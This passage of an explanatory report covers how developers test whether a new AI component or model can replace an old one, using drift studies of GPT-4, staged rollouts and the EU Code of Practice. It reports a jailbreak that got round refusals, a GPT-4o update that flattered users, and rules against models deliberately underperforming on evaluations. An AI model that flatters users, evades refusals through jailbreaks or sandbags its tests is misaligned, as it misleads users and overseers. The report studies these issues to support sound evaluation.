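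The experiments comprised 7,605 runs with five models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks. In the main comparison, a test of behavioural fingerprints, which combine features such as the length and structure of a run, had a reported power of 86%. Tests of success or failure had a power of zero, but every agent succeeded in every run of this comparison, so there was no decline in success to detect. The fingerprint test detected other changes in behaviour, which may not matter to a user. Bhardwaj writes that experiments with deliberately introduced faults are still in preparation.

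The perfect success rate also affects the reported savings. A sequential test, which stops once the evidence is strong enough, needed 22 runs instead of 100, but an agent that sometimes failed would usually need more because each failure counts against a pass. The runs were short, averaging 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model, so they resemble brief exchanges more than long software projects.

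Bhardwaj, Sharma and colleagues, and Oderinwale all tested methods they had developed themselves. Bhardwaj is the report's only author, and thanks one outside reader for comments on a draft.

### Replacing one component of an agent

Developers often want to replace only one part of an agent, such as the part that searches for information. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?*, show why the scores of whole agents are a poor guide to choosing a replacement part. In their example, two agents write literature reviews. Writer A's score is 0.8 times the share of required papers it receives, and writer B's is 0.5 times that share, so A is better when both receive the same papers. But A's agent finds 20% of the papers and B's finds 40%, so the agents score 0.16 and 0.20. A developer who concluded from these scores that B was the better writer and put it into A's agent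 would lower that agent's score from 0.16 to 0.10.

The same problem affected a real comparison of seven published agents. Under a conventional statistical analysis, 14 of the 21 pairs had a winner. But the top-ranked agent was the only one that had received the reference list of the review it was supposed to reproduce. Han and colleagues require both agents in a pair to have equal inputs and the same underlying model, so they reject 11 of the 21 comparisons, including seven of the 14 that had a winner.

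A fair comparison can show that one component is better than another, but not that it can take the other's place without changing the agent's results. For that, Han and colleagues propose a limit on how far the effects of a replacement can spread. They divide the agent's work into stages. Let Dₖ be the distance between the old and new agents' outputs after stage k, measured by the same cost of moving probability as in bisimulation metrics. Then

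Dₖ ≤ εₖ + ξₖ + LₖDₖ₋₁.

Here εₖ is the largest difference between the two versions of the stage given the same input. Lₖ is the largest factor by which the stage can multiply a difference in its input, and ξₖ allows for sudden jumps, for example when a stage keeps only the first ten items of a list. A replacement is acceptable if the limit for the final stage is below a chosen margin.

Suppose a new search component differs from the old one by 0.02, and the two later stages stay the same. If the first of those stages can at most double a difference, the second can at most triple it, and there are no jumps, the final outputs differ by at most 0.02 × 2 × 3 = 0.12. If each stage instead halves any difference, the limit is 0.005.

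The factor L plays a role similar to that of recovery in Ross and Bagnell's argument. If each of 100 steps adds a difference of 0.001 and L is 1, the limit at the end is 0.1. If L is 0.5, so that each step corrects half of any earlier difference, the limit stays below 0.002. If L is 1.1, the limit exceeds 1 after 49 steps, so it is useless for a difference measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

Han and colleagues use a separate distance to decide whether two systems behave alike. Like a bisimulation metric, it combines how much their current situations differ with how closely their next actions can be matched. It becomes a bisimulation metric if both systems have the same states and actions and the tester compares situations by their immediate reward. It is closest to Castro's on-policy version, because both use the actions that the systems actually choose. It can also compare systems with different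 tools, for example by matching one agent's web search with another's database query if the two have similar effects.

Components that behave differently can still be interchangeable. For example, two search components may return the same papers in a different order. This doesn't affect the agent's report if the next stage sorts them by date. But if the next stage keeps only the first ten papers, even a small difference in order can change the report.

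Han and colleagues say they could not test the limit on published agents, because the test requires choosing the input to each stage. Outsiders can recover an agent's intermediate results from its logs but cannot set them. A developer who controls the whole agent can save the input to a stage and run both components from it. But εₖ is the largest difference over every input that can reach the stage in the benchmark, and the developer can measure the difference only on the inputs they try.

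## When can a new model take over from the old one?

A new model is meant to differ from the old one, so whether it can take over depends on which differences are acceptable. Users of the same service may disagree about that.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-4 gave direct answers to 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak, a text meant to get round a model's refusals, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. A safety team would welcome both changes. GPT-4 also answered 97.6% of the questions in an opinion survey in March and 22.1% in June. A company that wants a neutral assistant might be pleased with that change, but a researcher who used the model to simulate survey answers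 would have to start again. Zou remarks in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether the models are getting better or worse.

### Changed behaviour and lost capability

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was deteriorating. Its most striking evidence came from questions such as whether 17077 is a prime number. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the first version of this test were prime. They also tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". In their view, both versions were guessing, and only the favoured guess had changed.

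Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composites in their revised study. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, so it got about 2% of the primes right and nearly 100% of the composites. Its score depends almost entirely on the mix of primes and composites, so a fair comparison has to use the same mix for both models.

The score also depends on which composites are tested. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and every other number prime would score about 84% without doing any division. GPT-4 got the same score in March, though that may be a coincidence. Chen and colleagues read GPT-4's working for eight numbers and found the logic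 mostly sound. Narayanan and Kapoor object that in such working the model lists the possible divisors but never tries them.

Their wider objection is that the study confused capability (what a model can do given a suitable prompt) with behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Models acquire their capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first phase. Fine-tuning is cheaper, happens regularly, and can bring out or suppress existing capabilities. The prime-number results fit this account. The prompt told the models to think step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, with replies averaging 638 characters, but in June it usually answered with just yes or no. Without that instruction, its accuracy fell by 9 points instead of 33, from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June.

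A tester can therefore run two comparisons. Keeping the prompt fixed shows what will happen to a customer who changes nothing. Giving each model its own best prompt, after equal effort to find it, shows whether the customer could recover the old results by rewriting the prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the first comparison also matters. A customer's product can stop working even when the new model still has the capability it needs.

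The software around the model also has to stay the same. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 recent "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website that tests programs automatically, and submitted the replies unchanged. In June, the models put formatting marks around their code that stopped it from running.

| Solutions that passed | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
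| Replies submitted unchanged | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| After removing text around the code | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

A customer whose software ran GPT-4's replies directly would have seen its success rate fall by 42 points. If the software had removed the formatting first, the rate would have risen by 18 points, though with only 50 problems a rise of that size could be due to chance.

Formatting can also make a successor look better than it is. In an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia, GPT-4 matched 1.2% of the expected answers in March and 37.8% in June. In at least one of the March failures, the model had found the right answer but gave it in a format the agent's software could not read. Singh kept the model the same and changed only the program that extracts the final answer from its text, and the score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

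### Answers that the successor loses

A new model with a higher average score can still fail questions that the old model answered correctly. The June version of GPT-4, for example, solved slightly more of 467 visual puzzles than the March version, but it failed some that the March version had solved.

Chen and colleagues' results on a medical licensing exam show how many right answers a model can lose in an update. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, a net loss of 4.2 points, while 12.2% of its answers changed. The share of questions it newly got wrong is therefore 4.2 points larger than the share it newly got right. Together the two shares are at most 12.2%, because some changes could have replaced one wrong answer with another. It follows that the model newly got between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions wrong and at most 4.0% right.

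Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's survey answers changed. Chance explains little of this, because only 2.8% of answers changed between two runs of the March version, and 7.0% between two runs of the June version.

Regressions matter most to customers who have built a product around a few prompts. Suppose the old model handles 80% of requests correctly and the new one 85%, because 6% of requests stop working and 11% start working. Each request that used to work then has a 7.5% chance of failing. If a product relies on ten such requests, and they fail independently, there is a 54% chance that at least one will fail, although the new model is better on average.

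Developers can train against regressions. In 2021, Sijie Yan and colleagues described a method for image classifiers called positive-congruent training, which adds distillation from the old model to the successor's ordinary training. The loss on each example is

ordinary loss + (α + βc) × distance from the old model's output,

where c is 1 if the old model got the example right and 0 if it did not. The constants α and β set how strongly the successor imitates the old model in general, and how much more strongly on examples that the old model got right. With β at zero, the successor would be under equal pressure to copy the old model's mistakes. The method needs examples with known answers, and cannot guarantee that the successor will keep the old model's right answers on new inputs. It may also cost part of the improvement that the developer wanted. An operator can instead keep sending certain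 kinds of request to the old model, and pay to run both.

Customers could check for regressions themselves if developers published more detail. Singh proposes that every claim of equivalence come with a declared margin, a paired test, the churn, the required sample size and the result for each question. The per-question results would let customers look up the questions most like their own.

### Replacing a model in stages

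An operator can switch users to the new model in stages. Engineers can begin by replaying logged requests through it, as OpenAI does before a release. A replay can reveal broken formats, new refusals and lost answers, but not how users would have reacted to the new replies.

Next, the operator can run both models in parallel. The new model receives every live request, but users see only the old model's replies. This also tests speed, cost and reliability under real load, with inputs too recent to be in the logs. If the models are agents, engineers have to block or simulate the new model's actions, because otherwise both might send the same refund. The parallel run may therefore miss faults that appear only when an agent deals with the consequences of its own actions.

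In a limited release, a small share of users get the new model's replies. This lets the operator detect complaints, abandoned conversations and problems that build up over several exchanges. Assigning each user to only one model is best, because someone who switches between them may react to the switching itself.

Small differences take a lot of traffic to detect, and rare failures may not appear at all. If complaints rise from 1% of conversations to 1.2%, the operator needs about 43,000 conversations with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level.

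Rollback, which means returning to the old model, limits the harm from a fault but does not detect it. If a service handles a million conversations a day and engineers take three days to notice a fault, a 1% release exposes 30,000 conversations to it, while a full release exposes three million. Rollback works only if the operator has kept the old model ready to run and the old model can use any files and notes the new one has written. It also cannot undo some actions an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

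Even a staged release can miss a fault that nobody measures. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users excessively. The company began withdrawing the update within days. By OpenAI's account, its automated evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the company's release checks specifically tested for flattery.

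Customers who use a model through an API can run these stages themselves only while both versions are available. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept its fixed versions for only a few months. The developer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker, but complained that nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation. If a provider offers no fixed versions, regular testing can at least show when the behaviour changed. *ChatLog* (2023) describes monthly and daily tests of ChatGPT based on 21 benchmarks.

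### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o as an option in ChatGPT. GPT-5 scored higher on standard benchmarks, but many users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, although developers could still use it through the API for the time being.

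In that announcement, OpenAI said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It said it had since worked on the personality of its newer models and given users more control over their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage is hard to interpret. If it includes people on the free plan, who could not choose GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. A small share shows that most users had accepted the newer models or had never looked for the old one, but not that the newer models could do for the remaining users what GPT-4o had done.

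The benchmarks had not measured what mattered to these users. A developer could add warmth to its tests and set a margin for it, but might also decide not to restore all of it. People in the trial had also liked the flattering update of April 2025. When a developer thinks that a behaviour harms users who enjoy it, it cannot decide whether the new model should keep that behaviour just by collecting more test data.

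### When safety evidence carries over

A developer that has tested one model thoroughly would like to reuse the results for the next. System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, usually give the new model's results next to those of its predecessors. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, for example, it said the model was just as well aligned as Opus 4.5, based on an automated audit of behaviours such as deception.

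Comparing a new model with its predecessor has two advantages. If both models take the same tests under the same conditions, many flaws in the tests affect both results and partly cancel. The old model also has a record in actual use, which no test before release can provide. But the comparison shows only whether the risk has changed, so the new model may be no worse than the old one and still be too dangerous.

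The old model's safety record is also difficult to apply to the new model. Suppose the old model has had ten million conversations without a serious incident, which puts its incident rate below about three in ten million at 95% confidence. The new model then agrees with it on all of 3,000 test prompts, which puts the rate of disagreement below about 0.1% at the same confidence. The new model's incident rate can exceed the old model's by up to the rate of disagreement, so its upper limit is about one incident in 1,000 conversations, more than 3,000 times the old model's limit. To establish a lower limit, the developer needs tests that target serious incidents directly, or a good argument based on how the two models were made.

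### The EU's conditions

The European Union has rules for this kind of inheritance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts prepared the Code, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

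That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to the most advanced models. It requires every signatory to consider four "systemic risks": help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each risk separately, a developer may do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model".

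A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

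The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, all its scores are lower than or equal to those of the reference, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
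3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information about the reference.

If a model qualifies, the developer does not need independent outsiders to evaluate it for that risk. The developer also does not have to give outside evaluators access to the model after release or publish a summary of its safety report.

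The second condition makes the exemption most useful for models weaker than the reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three sizes of model together. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one, it may not have to prove everything again for the smaller one. A successor clearly more capable than the old model would usually fail the condition and need the full assessment.

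### For and against the exemption

Reusing the old model's evaluation can save considerable work. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of a single risk, and qualified outside evaluators can be hard to find. If every small update needed a new outside evaluation, developers might postpone fixes, including fixes to safeguards, and evaluators would have less time for models that are substantially new. For some risks, it is also reasonable to infer the new model's safety from the old one's results. If a large model does not know enough to help with a biological weapon, a smaller one that scores lower on tests of the relevant knowledge probably does not either.

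The inference is weaker for risks that depend on what a model tends to do. In Tang and Yen's experiment, two students had nearly equal scores in science and mathematics, but one avoided harm almost twice as often as the other. A pair like this could pass the benchmark condition. The third condition covers such a difference only if the developer knows about it or has grounds to suspect it. A developer that looks less carefully will know of fewer differences, unless the AI Office asks what it did to find them.

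The Code also gives no numerical thresholds for "negligible" and "minor". Its condition on scores resembles a non-inferiority test, but the developer chooses the margin. Outside evaluators might challenge that choice, though the exemption removes the requirement to involve them. The benchmarks must still follow the Code's general rules for evaluations, which include trying to bring out a model's full abilities and to prevent it from deliberately underperforming.

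The Code limits how far a long series of small changes can go without a new full assessment. A model released after the Code's publication can become a reference only if it has completed the full assessment. On a plain reading, a model that relied on the exemption does not qualify, so a developer cannot use it to exempt the next one. However, models from before July 2025 can serve as references without having completed the assessment, provided that nobody has reasonable grounds to consider their risks unacceptable.

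A reference can also lose its status, for example when new evidence shows that it is more dangerous than its developer believed. The developer then has six months to either find another reference for the models that relied on it or complete the work the developer skipped. The clause does not itself require the developer to withdraw those models in the meantime.
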